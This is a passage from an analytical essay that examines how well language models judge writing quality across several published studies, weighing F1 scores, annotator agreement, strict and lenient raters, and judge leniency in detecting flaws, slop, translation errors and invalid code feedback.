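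Llama 3.3 made more than twice as many flags as o3-mini and flagged something in nearly every translation, yet their F1 scores are almost the same. The difference does show in a separate score for texts in which the model, the human or both marked nothing. Llama 3.3 scored 0.39 and o3-mini scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

A model that flags too much in one task may flag too little in another, so a count of flags from one kind of text is a poor guide to what a writer will get on another. GPT-4o made 4,866 flags in the translations, more than twice as many as the translators did. When it looked for propaganda techniques in news articles, it made 246 flags, while the human experts had marked 1,439. Its propaganda flags were, on average, more than twice as long as the experts'.

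F1 is even less informative when a judge gets nothing right. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), a paper on translation errors, points out that character-level F1 gives a judge that wrongly marks one character the same zero as one that wrongly marks a long stretch. So on a text with no errors, a judge that makes a single mistaken flag scores the same as one that flags every sentence.

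*Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), also about translation, notes that a judge given narrow criteria may miss real errors, while one given very broad criteria often produces unreliable flags. Its method first filters out translations that seem to need no further checking, then decides how many types of error to look for in the rest. If the filter works, errors are more common in the remaining translations, so a judge with the same skill will have higher precision there.

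The close-reading study's prompt asked for as many expressions as possible, which may have encouraged the models to flag too much. Confirming this would take more than an F1 of 13.5. It would require GPT-5's precision and recall, and the number of quotations it returned for each passage. A fairer comparison of its skill at the two tasks would give it the expressions the writers saw and ask for a yes or no on each. Every candidate would then have a label, and quotation length would no longer affect the result.

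## Could the gap come from the human labels?

GPT-5 is scored against the writers' labels. If those labels were less complete or less consistent for flaws than for novelty, GPT-5 would score lower on flaws even if it were equally good at finding both.

### Which parts of the text have labels

Writers could mark additional creative phrases, but not flaws, in the half of each passage that the study's program had not highlighted. In their slides, Saakyan and colleagues describe these additions as phrases whose wording was not unusual enough for the program to highlight. Awkward phrases, such as "And so Alice flourished", can also consist of ordinary words.

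This difference favours novelty only if the scoring counted the additions, and Saakyan and colleagues' published totals suggest that it did. In the main part of the study, 427 of the highlighted expressions were judged novel by at least one writer. The follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 brought in another 269. Even if the writers had found all of those novel, the total would be 696. The revised study reports 722 novel expressions, so that figure must include phrases the writers added. If it includes all 241 additions, they make up a third of the novel labels. The scoring probably used the same set, because according to a footnote, the models could ignore punctuation boundaries to mirror how writers added phrases.

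So the novel labels probably cover whole passages, while the flaw labels cover only half of each. If GPT-5 did equally well in both halves, this would explain only part of the gap. F1 is twice the number of matches, divided by the number of quotations plus the number of labels. If the writers had rated everything, the matches and labels would double, while the number of quotations would stay the same. For example, the F1 of a judge with ten quotations, five labels and one match would rise from 13 to 20. The new score would always be less than twice the old one, so GPT-5's 13.5 for flaws would rise to less than 27, still below its 41.3 for novelty.

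The limit holds only if flaws are no more common in the half without ratings. This is likely, because the wording in that half is less unusual. A direct check would be to show writers the quotations that matched no label, mixed with other phrases from the same passages, and ask whether they fit.

### How the writers gave their answers

Writers had to give a reason only when they labeled an expression novel, though they could also comment on flaws. Saakyan and colleagues print four examples of non-pragmatic expressions, two of which have a comment. One writer objected that "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" mixes metaphors. The tape "suspended between her fingers like a frozen gesture" has no comment, so a reader has to guess what was wrong with it.

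Writers may have chosen the novel labels more carefully because they had to give a reason for each one. A writer who can't explain what is original about a phrase may decide that it isn't original, whereas a vague feeling that something was off was enough for a flaw label. The extra typing may also have discouraged some writers from labeling expressions as novel. The writers took two to three hours for ten passages, or roughly 30 to 45 seconds per highlighted expression, including the time to read the passage and write the reasons.

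The form may have produced some flaw labels by accident. Writers turned on a switch to answer yes to a question. If the switches started in the off position, any expression a writer skipped would be recorded as not novel, making no sense and not fitting its context. The instructions don't give the starting position, though they do stress that writers must answer all three questions. Skipped expressions cannot account for most of the flaw labels, because each would also be recorded as making no sense. In the main study, at least one writer marked 535 expressions as not fitting, but only 216 expressions had a writer who marked them as making no sense. Some flaw labels could still be accidental if a writer answered one question and forgot the next.

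The program also decided where each expression began and ended. Writers could choose their own boundaries when they added a creative phrase, but not when they rejected an expression. One printed example, from a *New Yorker* passage, is "the child who was at once a present fundamental fact but". A writer called it "a misadventure of poor word choice, punctuation, and structure", and the cut-off after "but" probably contributed to that judgment.

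### How often the writers agreed

Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for whether an expression fits. They use free-marginal kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what they would reach by choosing every answer equally often. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50% agreement, so the formula is

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 × agreement − 1

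A kappa of 0.78 means that two writers gave the same answer 89% of the time, and 0.72 means 86%.

Saakyan and colleagues chose this measure because both labels are rare, which distorts the more common measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the raters gave each answer. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners examined 60 eyes to decide whether to approve breeding. They agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but Cohen's kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the shared answers were "yes". With the same 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", it was 0.77. The free-marginal formula gives 0.77 in both cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* also reports that Cohen's kappa tends to understate agreement on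 a rare category.

Free-marginal kappa has the opposite weakness. When a label is rare, two raters will agree on most items just because both usually say no. Suppose each rater flags 8% of expressions, independently of the other. They both flag 0.6% of expressions and both pass 84.6%, so they agree on 85.3%, which gives a kappa of about 0.71. If they each flag 7%, kappa is about 0.74. Saakyan and colleagues put the rates of the two labels at 7% and 8%, so the 0.72 for fit is about what two raters would score if they flagged expressions independently.

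However, those rates are probably too low. They match the 589 non-pragmatic and 722 novel expressions divided by all 8,618 ratings. An expression that two of three writers rejected therefore adds three ratings to the denominator but only one to the numerator, instead of two. If the true rates are higher, raters would agree less often by chance, and a kappa of 0.72 would be better than it looks.

In the main study, three writers rated each of 2,514 highlighted expressions. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree. According to the published figures, 14% of pairs disagreed about fit, so the writers must have split on about 21% of the expressions.

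| | Novel | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions with this label from at least one writer | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Pairs of writers who gave the same answer | 89% | 86% |
| Expressions on which the three writers split | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Agreement beyond chance, possible range | 0 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.43 |

The share of expressions on which the writers split is almost the same as the share that anyone rejected. There can be very few expressions that all three writers thought out of place, probably a few dozen at most, and the same is true of novelty. (The kappas are rounded averages over ten batches of passages, so the exact number is uncertain.)

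The figures don't show whether one writer or two rejected each disputed expression. If it was always one, the writers agreed no more than they would by chance. If it was always two, they rejected 14% of what they rated, and their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last row of the table gives these two extremes. The actual agreement is somewhere in between, and calculating it requires the individual ratings, which Saakyan and colleagues release on request.

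The ranges for the two labels are nearly identical, so the agreement figures are not good evidence that the flaw labels are noisier. The kappa for fit is lower mostly because more expressions received that label. The difference of 0.06 is also small compared with the variation between batches (standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.12).

Both sets of labels may still be noisy. The scoring appears to count an expression as flawed if any one of the three writers rejected it. If only one writer rejected an expression and GPT-5 accepts it, as the other two writers did, that would count as a false negative.

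### Strict and lenient writers

There is better evidence that some writers were stricter than others. Saakyan and colleagues fitted statistical models that estimate each writer's tendency to give a label, after allowing for the passage, its source and how unusual the wording was. The variance in this tendency between writers was 2.00 for whether an expression fits and 0.53 for whether it is creative.

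These variances are on a logarithmic scale, so they are easier to understand as percentages. The table shows how often three writers would label an expression with average wording from *The New Yorker*. One writer has a typical tendency to give the label, and the other two have tendencies one standard deviation below and above that.

| Tendency to give the label | Says it does not fit | Says it is creative |
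|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Typical | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| High | 7.5% | 7.2% |

A writer with a high tendency to reject expressions would reject about 16 times as many as a writer with a low tendency. For labeling expressions "creative", the ratio is only about four. If three writers with low, middle and high tendencies read the same passage, the strictest would supply about three quarters of the rejections. The writer who used "creative" most freely would supply a little over half of those labels.

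Differences in strictness affect the scores because different people read different passages. Three writers rated each batch of ten passages. There were ten batches and 26 writers, so most writers read only one batch. The number of flaws marked in a passage therefore depends partly on whether a strict writer read it. A judge could rank every expression perfectly from most to least awkward and still flag too many or too few. Worked examples in the prompt would help only a little, because most of the people who labelled the examples didn't label the test passages.

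A strict writer who rejects 7.5% of the expressions in a *New Yorker* story may be fussy, or may notice faults that the others miss. Differences in strictness are a problem for the scoring either way, but they don't show that the writers were careless.

The two variances come from different data, so the comparison is not exact. The figure for fit is based on 7,455 ratings of highlighted expressions. The figure for creativity is based on 15,725, because the researchers added the phrases that writers had picked out themselves and counted a phrase as not creative for any writer who had not picked it. Many of those added ratings were not deliberate decisions, and they may have made the writers look more or less alike than they were. "Creative" is also a narrower label than "novel", since the expression must also make sense and fit.

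The same gap appears in the researchers' other analyses, where the variance is between 1.48 and 1.85 for fit and about 0.5 for creativity. These analyses reuse most of the same ratings, so they only weakly confirm it. A proper comparison would apply the same model to the novelty and fit ratings of the highlighted expressions alone.

### What would a professional writer score?

Noisy labels lower every judge's score, including a human's. They could explain why the score of 13.5 is low, but not a difference between a model and a professional writer scored against the same labels. We need the writer's score to find out whether there is such a difference.

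Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a fair way to compare a model with human annotators. They leave out one annotator and measure how well that person's answers, and then the model's, match those of the remaining annotators. They repeat this with each annotator left out in turn. The model passes if it does at least about as well as the left-out person in half or more of the comparisons, with a small allowance because models are cheaper.

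For the close-reading study, this would mean scoring one writer against the other two. Saakyan and colleagues don't report this baseline, and almost any result would fit the published figures. The table below shows how that writer would score on flaws under different assumptions about the disputed expressions.

| Disputed expressions that two writers rejected | Left-out writer's F1 |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 15 |
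| One in four | 30 |
| One in two | 51 |

Judging by GPT-5's score of 13.5, a professional writer would do about as well as GPT-5 in the first case and much better in the last. But the writer's scores would be directly comparable with GPT-5's only if both had rated the same highlighted expressions.

Other studies do report how well people match each other. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had three experts mark problems in AI-written text. When one expert's marks were scored against another's, with partial credit for overlap, precision was 0.57. It was only 0.23 if the experts also had to name the same type of problem. Without that requirement, the best models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, reached 0.46. They were therefore about four fifths as precise as an expert, even though 0.46 looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1. But precision doesn't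 count the problems a judge misses, so the models may have been further behind.

Kasner and colleagues found that how much human annotators agree with each other varies a lot between tasks. When models marked errors in short reports generated from data, such as weather forecasts, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two human annotators. Their F1 scores were still low. On propaganda techniques, the best model scored 0.16 on a measure of how well two sets of spans line up, while expert annotators scored 0.31 with each other.

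Kasner and colleagues also checked 108 of the human marks on the data reports and judged only 45% of them fully correct. In a similar check that also covered propaganda, they had judged about half of the models' marks correct. The human annotators were paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and professional writers may well be more careful. But matching human labels is a poor goal if more than half of them are at least partly wrong, because a model would lose points for correcting the annotators' mistakes.

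A newer test suits the close-reading data better. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out that Calderon and colleagues' procedure needs the same people to label every item, which the writers in the close-reading study did not do. Their alternative needs at least three human answers per item. It replaces one with the model's answer and measures whether agreement falls, repeating this over many random samples of items. By default, a model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test, and the close-reading study has more than 2,500, each with three answers.

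Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement beyond chance is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators agree too little for the model to match them. The flaw labels would reach 0.2 if two writers, rather than one, had rejected about a third of the disputed expressions, and the novel labels would reach it with about a quarter. If the flaw labels fall short, a low F1 on them is weak evidence of how well a model reads, and a new study would need more writers per passage to measure that.

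## Do models mark the passages that editors object to?

Four other studies compare models' criticism of style with people's, using news articles, AI-written literary paragraphs, very short stories and literary translations. They can show whether models have the same trouble with different texts and readers.

### Copy editors and "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and AI research what they meant by it. They reduced the answers to seven types of problem:

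- Density: many words that carry little information.
- Relevance: material that does not serve the question or topic.
- Factuality: false or misleading claims.
- Bias: a one-sided claim, or no point of view where the text needs one.
- Structure: repetition and formulaic patterns.
- Coherence: poor organization that makes the text hard to follow.
- Tone: unnatural phrasing, needless jargon, wordiness or a style that doesn't suit the context.

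Their guide gives "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry" as an example of unnatural phrasing. The sentence is grammatical, but most people would write that the puddle had dried up. Saakyan and colleagues would probably have called it non-pragmatic.

Three copy editors, each with 15 to 30 years of experience, used the guide to assess news articles (871 words on average) and short answers to search queries. Journalists wrote some of the articles and AI models wrote others. For each text, an editor decided whether it was slop overall and then marked the problem spans. All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which let the researchers measure agreement.

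Three models received the same guide and gave their own verdicts on whole texts:

| | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 42% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 25% | 8% |

The editors called about 35% of the texts slop, so a judge picking texts at random would have a precision of about 35%. GPT-5's precision was barely higher, and it missed most of the texts the editors had called slop.

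But the editors did no better at predicting each other. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was -0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and GPT-5's kappa with the editors was 0.01, so these verdicts can't show that the model is a worse judge than an editor. The editors seem to have disagreed about how much slop is too much. Texts with more marked spans were more likely to get a "slop" verdict (a correlation of 0.63), but one editor marked 12.6 spans per article and another marked 3.7.

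The editors appear to agree much more about which spans to mark. For each pair, between 64% and 80% of the text that one editor marked overlapped with the other's marks. In the paper's table, GPT-5's marks had a character-level precision of 14% and a recall of 11%, but the paper's prose gives 8% and 12%. When GPT-5 saw five worked examples, its recall was 10% according to the table and 19% according to the prose. All of GPT-5's figures are low, and it mostly marked the same text with or without the examples.

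The gap between GPT-5 and the editors is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The published formula gives two editors a perfect score for any text in which neither marked anything. Shaib and colleagues report the editors' agreement on articles by paragraph, and many paragraphs must have had no marks. The two editors who marked the least had the highest agreement, 80%, as one would expect if unmarked paragraphs were raising the score. GPT-5 was instructed to extract the spans in a paragraph that indicate slop, which may have encouraged it to mark something in paragraphs that the editors had left alone.

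Even so, GPT-5's result is poor. The published counts and lengths suggest that an editor marked roughly 15% of the words in an average article. Marking text at random would then give a precision of about 15%, so GPT-5 did not clearly do better than chance. In the close-reading study, by contrast, GPT-5's score for non-pragmatic expressions was well above the score for random picks.

Shaib and colleagues also asked GPT-5 about one type of problem at a time. It marked at least one span in 80% of the news articles, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 83% at picking out the articles the editors had marked. They take this to mean that the model largely agrees with the editors about which articles contain slop. However, the editors had marked something in 82% of the articles, so picking 80% of the articles at random would do about as well.

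The results for each type of problem show how freely GPT-5 flagged:

| Type of problem | Articles the editors marked | Articles GPT-5 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 14% | 91% |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% |
| Coherence | 32% | 82% |
| Density | 32% | 100% |
| Structure | 55% | 68% |
| Tone | 56% | 77% |

At least 84% of GPT-5's bias flags were on articles where the editors marked no bias, and that minimum assumes it flagged every article where they did. The paper reports an F1 of 0.84 for the presence of bias, but the highest F1 possible with these rates is about 0.27. The reported figure was presumably calculated by counting an article as a match if the editors marked any type of problem in it.

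GPT-5 made 374 marks in this test and the editors made 135. It was therefore far stricter than the editors when it looked for a particular problem, although it was far more lenient than they were when it judged a whole text. On average, its precision was 16% and its recall was 3%.

### Flaws in AI-written literary prose

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* tested models from 2024, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but its list of flaws is still useful. Eight writers edited 200 AI-written paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven types. Eighteen writers then used these types to label the 8,035 edits they made to 1,057 paragraphs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote those paragraphs, which were mostly literary fiction.

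| Type of flaw | Example or description | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "seemed to hover", where "hovered" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | "a silent reminder of everything it once meant" | 18% |
| Cliché | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
| Purple prose | "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" | The last three types together: 17% |
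| Lack of specificity and detail | General statements where a reader needs a scene | |
| Tense inconsistency | An accidental shift between past and present | |

Most of these flaws are matters of taste, and experts who objected to the same words often gave different reasons. Three writers marked the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, and the third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. This helps explain why the experts agreed much less often when a match also required the same type of problem. On that stricter test, the best models had a precision of 0.21, close to the experts' 0.23, so they were further behind the experts in choosing the words than in naming the problem. Giving the models 25 worked examples instead of five did not help.

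A model's objections can differ from a writer's. In one printed example, a paragraph about an office worker called Jackson, both marked the phrase "a tapestry of modernity". The writer marked seven spans in all, three of them for poor sentence structure, while the model marked nine and labelled every one a cliché or purple prose.

The models' precision of 0.46 for the words alone is hard to interpret because the precision expected by chance depends on how much of the text was marked. The writer marked about 100 of the paragraph's 177 words, so marking words at random would have given a precision of about 57%. About 61 (69%) of the 88 words that the model marked were also in the writer's spans. Other paragraphs may have far fewer marks. Without the average share of marked text, we can't tell how far above chance either the models or the experts were.

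The study also includes a more practical test, described in full in the 2025 revision. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the AI-written original, one edited by another writer, and one in which a model had rewritten the problem spans. A writer chose those spans for half of the paragraphs, and the model chose them for the other half.

The writers' own edits had an average rank of about 1.5, where 1 is best, and the originals about 2.5. The model's edits averaged 1.99 in both conditions. The researchers conclude that improving AI-written text depends more on the quality of the rewriting than on finding the spans.

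This is good evidence that a model's choices can be useful without matching an expert's, but it may not apply to better drafts. The writers made about eight edits per 205-word paragraph, so a model could pick many different spans and still find something worth fixing. In a polished passage with one awkward phrase, rewriting the wrong span would leave the problem in place and might spoil a good sentence.

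### Does the feedback address the main problem?

An editor also has to decide which problems matter most. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested this by damaging short stories on purpose. They took 326 stories and made three damaged versions of each. One story is about a family on vacation in Italy who ask a stranger to take their photograph:

| Damage | Effect on the story | Score for fixing the damage |
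|---|---|---|
| Machine translation into German and back, ten times | "They obliged" becomes "You hesitated" | 0.58 |
| Two neighbouring sentences swapped | The stranger obliges after the family has praised the picture | 0.38 |
| One sentence deleted | The stranger is missing, so "They obliged" refers to nobody | 0.37 |

Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave feedback on the damaged and original stories. Three human raters assessed each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. They wrote their own feedback before seeing the model's, which made them read the story carefully. Their answers became scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit where only some of the suggestions were good. The last column of the table shows the average score, across all the models, for whether following the feedback would undo the damage.

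The models were better at spotting garbled wording than missing or out-of-order events. The test may explain some of this difference, because a story can still make sense without one of its sentences, and a reader who has never seen the original may have no reason to think anything is missing. Swapped sentences are a fairer test, because they often put events in a visibly wrong order.

The stronger models rarely gave generic advice:

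| | Specific to the story | Would improve the story | Would fix the biggest problem | Would undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

So the models' usual weakness was in choosing what to comment on. They could make a specific, sensible suggestion that didn't address the biggest problem.

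The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the models' scores. When told that the story had one problem and asked to find it, the models scored only 0.44 for fixing the biggest problem. When asked for a bulleted list and given types of problem to consider, they scored 0.72. Rashkin and colleagues find it surprising that the more direct request did worse, but a list contains several suggestions, any of which might address the main problem. The lists were also more than four times as long, and a writer who receives one still has to work out which item matters most.

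#### Praise and criticism

The prompts told the models to reply that the text was "perfect as-is" if they found no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave this reply at random would be correct about 25% of the time.

| | How often it called a story perfect | Share of those stories that were undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 176B | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 29% |
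| GPT-4 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 52% |

The weakest models praised stories whether or not they had been damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most careful, but about half of the stories it called perfect had been damaged. It also found fault with nearly every story, including most of the originals.

How often the models called a story perfect also depended on the prompt. Some prompts included two worked examples, one of which was an undamaged story with the "perfect" reply. The models called stories perfect in 24% of cases with these examples and 12% without them.

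An undamaged story isn't necessarily a perfect one, so criticism of an original could be fair. But the raters thought less of it. For original stories, the models' suggestions scored 0.63 for improving the story and 0.49 for fixing its biggest problem, lower than for any kind of damaged story. People were more likely to say that a story had no issues. When they did criticize, they mentioned spelling, grammar and coherence more often than the models did, while the models talked more about style and about adding or removing information. (Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted the comments into these categories, so this comparison itself relies on a model's judgement.)

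As with slop, the raters did not agree well on whether a story needed more work. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.15 for whether the "perfect" verdicts were right and 0.33 for whether feedback would fix the biggest problem.

### Literary translation

The most recent of the four studies, *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026), used a much stronger model. It covers Dutch and Catalan translations of extracts of about 150 words from English or Russian poems, short stories and thrillers. Each extract had a version by a professional literary translator, one by GPT-4o, and one in which a professional had corrected GPT-4o's output. Professional translators marked the errors in all of these and could also give "Kudos" to an especially good solution. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set to high, then marked errors in the same translations.

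Overall, 92 of GPT-5.2's 325 errors matched one of the 284 that the professionals had marked. That is a precision of 28%, a recall of 32% and an F1 of about 30. The counts for individual texts add up to the following totals, which differ from the published ones by one or two:

| Translation | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
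| Human | 49 | 104 | 14 | 13% | 29% |
| Machine, corrected by a human | 80 | 110 | 29 | 26% | 36% |
| Machine | 157 | 109 | 48 | 44% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 marked twice as many errors as the professionals in the human translations and a third fewer in the machine translations. Gerrits and colleagues call this a systematic bias in favour of machine-translated text.

A simpler explanation for the counts is that GPT-5.2 marked about 12 errors per text, whoever had translated it. A judge that does this will mark too many errors in a good translation and too few in a bad one, even if it has no preference for machine-written language. GPT-5.2's recall was also similar for all three kinds of translation, and its precision was lowest for the human translations largely because they had the fewest errors to find.

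The particular phrases that GPT-5.2 marked are better evidence of a problem with creative writing. It marked 15 of the 38 solutions (39%) that the professionals had praised with Kudos, seven of them as major errors. It marked only 32% of the solutions they considered wrong. The numbers are small, and with 12 flags in 150 words, some will fall on good phrases by chance. Still, a translator who followed the model's advice would give up a lot of their best work.

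Some of the flags were mistaken. An American "second floor" is one level above the ground, which Europeans call the first floor. The human translator correctly wrote "eerste verdieping", Dutch for "first floor", but GPT-5.2 marked it as an error. It accepted the machine's literal "tweede verdieping", which is one floor too high. It was also inconsistent, since it accepted "eerste verdieping" in the corrected machine translation.

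GPT-5.2 marked half of the accuracy errors that the professionals had found (58 of 117), but only about a fifth of the errors in style (23 of 111) and in linguistic conventions (11 of 56). It labelled more than three quarters of its flags as accuracy errors. It marked more errors than the professionals did in the poems (137 to 84), which tend to depart further from the wording of the original, and fewer in the thrillers (93 to 107).

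In a separate task involving phrases that can't be translated routinely, GPT-5.2 classified each translation as a creative departure, a reproduction of the original or an omission. It agreed with the human annotators on 63.6% of the phrases, compared with the 62.4% it would have scored by answering "reproduction" every time. When the researchers had earlier asked a model to find such phrases itself, it marked almost every sentence.

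The study covered only 27 translations. The professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations, and may have been more forgiving of deliberate choices in their own or a close colleague's work. That could make the model's over-marking of those texts look worse than it was, but it would not explain why the model accepted the wrong floor.

### Matching an editor and helping a writer

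In all four studies, how much a model criticized depended heavily on what it was asked to do. GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, but found a density problem in every news article when asked for one. GPT-5.2 marked about the same number of errors in good and bad translations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was allowed to call a story perfect but seldom did. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how much work a draft needs, at least until someone has checked how many flags the same model and prompt produce on a text known to be good.

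The studies differ on which problems models find most easily. In translation, GPT-5.2 did much better on accuracy than on style. In the news articles, GPT-5's marks for factuality had a precision of 12%, compared with 26% for density and 25% for structure. This is probably because a translation comes with an original to check it against, whereas in a news article a false quotation may look exactly like a real one, while repetition and padding are visible in the text.

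They also use different standards of success, which probably explains much of the variation in the scores. For the slop and translation scores, a model had to choose the same words as an editor who had worked independently. The story raters read each suggestion and only had to decide whether it would help. That is an easier test for a model, because people can recognize a good suggestion they would not have made themselves. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on it, although it is a far weaker model than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The ranking test in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* is similar, since the writers judged the finished paragraph without seeing which spans the model had chosen.

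A writer looking for advice may care more about this second standard. A flag can be useful even if it doesn't match an editor's marks, and some of the unmatched flags in the slop study may have been reasonable. But editors would still reject some unmatched flags after a second look. In the translation study, the professionals had praised 15 of the phrases that GPT-5.2 called errors.

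## Do models also miss errors that have a right answer?

When a model and an editor disagree about style, the model may simply have different taste. But some errors aren't a matter of taste, such as grammatical mistakes or an abstract that contradicts the paper's results. If models miss these too, differences in taste can't fully explain why they fail to point out bad writing.

The other explanations are that the judge is lenient or that it is blind. A lenient judge detects signs of a problem but flags only the clearest cases, while a blind judge detects nothing. Both leave errors unflagged, so we can't distinguish them by counting misses.

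### Accepting bad work

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Language models wrote comments on each program, and human experts labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the invalid comments suggested something incorrect, and about a fifth referred to code that the student hadn't written. Of the fourteen models that then judged the comments, most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

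Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any model. The table shows what these rates would mean for 100 comments, 20 of them invalid. The typical judge in the table accepts 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bad comments caught | 5 | 11 |
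| Bad comments missed | 15 | 9 |
| Good comments wrongly rejected | 3 | 13 |
| Comments judged correctly | 82 | 78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro catches twice as many invalid comments but has the lower accuracy, because most comments are valid. Only about 7.5% of comments in the real data were invalid. At that rate, the typical judge would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted every comment.

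#### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a judge has some level of doubt about each comment and rejects the comment if that doubt exceeds a threshold. Its results then depend on the threshold and on its discrimination, which is how much more doubt bad comments raise than good ones. (Psychologists call discrimination "sensitivity", a word also used for recall.) Lowering the threshold makes the judge reject more bad comments, but also more good ones.

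A judge could catch 25% of bad comments because it discriminates very well but has a very high threshold, or because it rejects a quarter of all comments at random. This judge rejects 4% of good comments, which rules out random rejection. But both rates describe the judge at a single threshold, or operating point, so they don't show how many more bad comments it would catch, or how many more good ones it would reject, if the threshold were lower.

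To estimate that, we need an assumption about how doubt varies. A common assumption is that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, one for good comments and one for bad. The distance between their centres then measures how well a judge tells good comments from bad, and it is about 1.1 standard deviations for both the typical judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the assumption holds, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at this than the typical judge and only rejected comments more readily.

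Leniency explains many of the misses, but not all. With a distance of 1.1, a judge that caught 70% of the invalid comments would wrongly reject about 30% of the valid ones. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strict enough to reject a sixth of the valid ones. The judges probably could not tell that many of these were invalid.

The set-up may have made the judges more likely to accept the comments. The prompt presented the comments as a teaching assistant's and included the assistant's corrected program. The same model had written both, so a judge that accepted a wrong correction would also accept the matching comment.

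#### Correcting for leniency

One of two corrections Jain and colleagues tried was a veto, which counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The improvement is small, since a veto can't catch comments that no judge rejects.

Their other correction estimates how many of a model's comments are valid. It uses this relationship:

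share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Here g is the true share of valid comments, a is the share of valid comments the judge accepts, and r is the share of invalid comments it rejects. In the example with 100 comments, the typical judge accepts 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 92%, although only 80% are valid. If a labelled sample has already shown that a is 0.96 and r is 0.25, solving the equation for g gives the correct figure of 80%.

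The full method fits these quantities for all the models and judges at once. With human labels for five of the six models, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 percentage points, compared with a maximum error of 2.8 points for the veto. This comparison probably favors the method, because the 1.2 is averaged over the six choices of which model to leave out, while the 2.8 appears to be the largest of six errors.

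The correction also assumes that a judge's a and r stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. It estimates how many comments are bad without identifying which ones, so it can help a developer choose between models but can't help a student decide whether to trust a particular comment.

### Grammar

People can disagree about whether a comment on code is valid. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a test with firmer answers. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and every error had to be indisputable according to the language's authorities, which excluded matters of style. One Finnish sentence, for example, uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan".

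The linguists were trying to trick the models. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it, by missing an error or flagging a correct sentence. For each language, the researchers selected 50 sentences with errors and 50 without, favouring the hardest. They then asked 53 models whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

On average, the models flagged 44% of the sentences with errors and 46% of the correct ones (they accepted the other 54%). Burkert and colleagues emphasize that the models flagged too few sentences, and suspect that the models had seen many of the same mistakes in their training data. But a lower threshold for flagging would not have helped, because the average model could not distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones.

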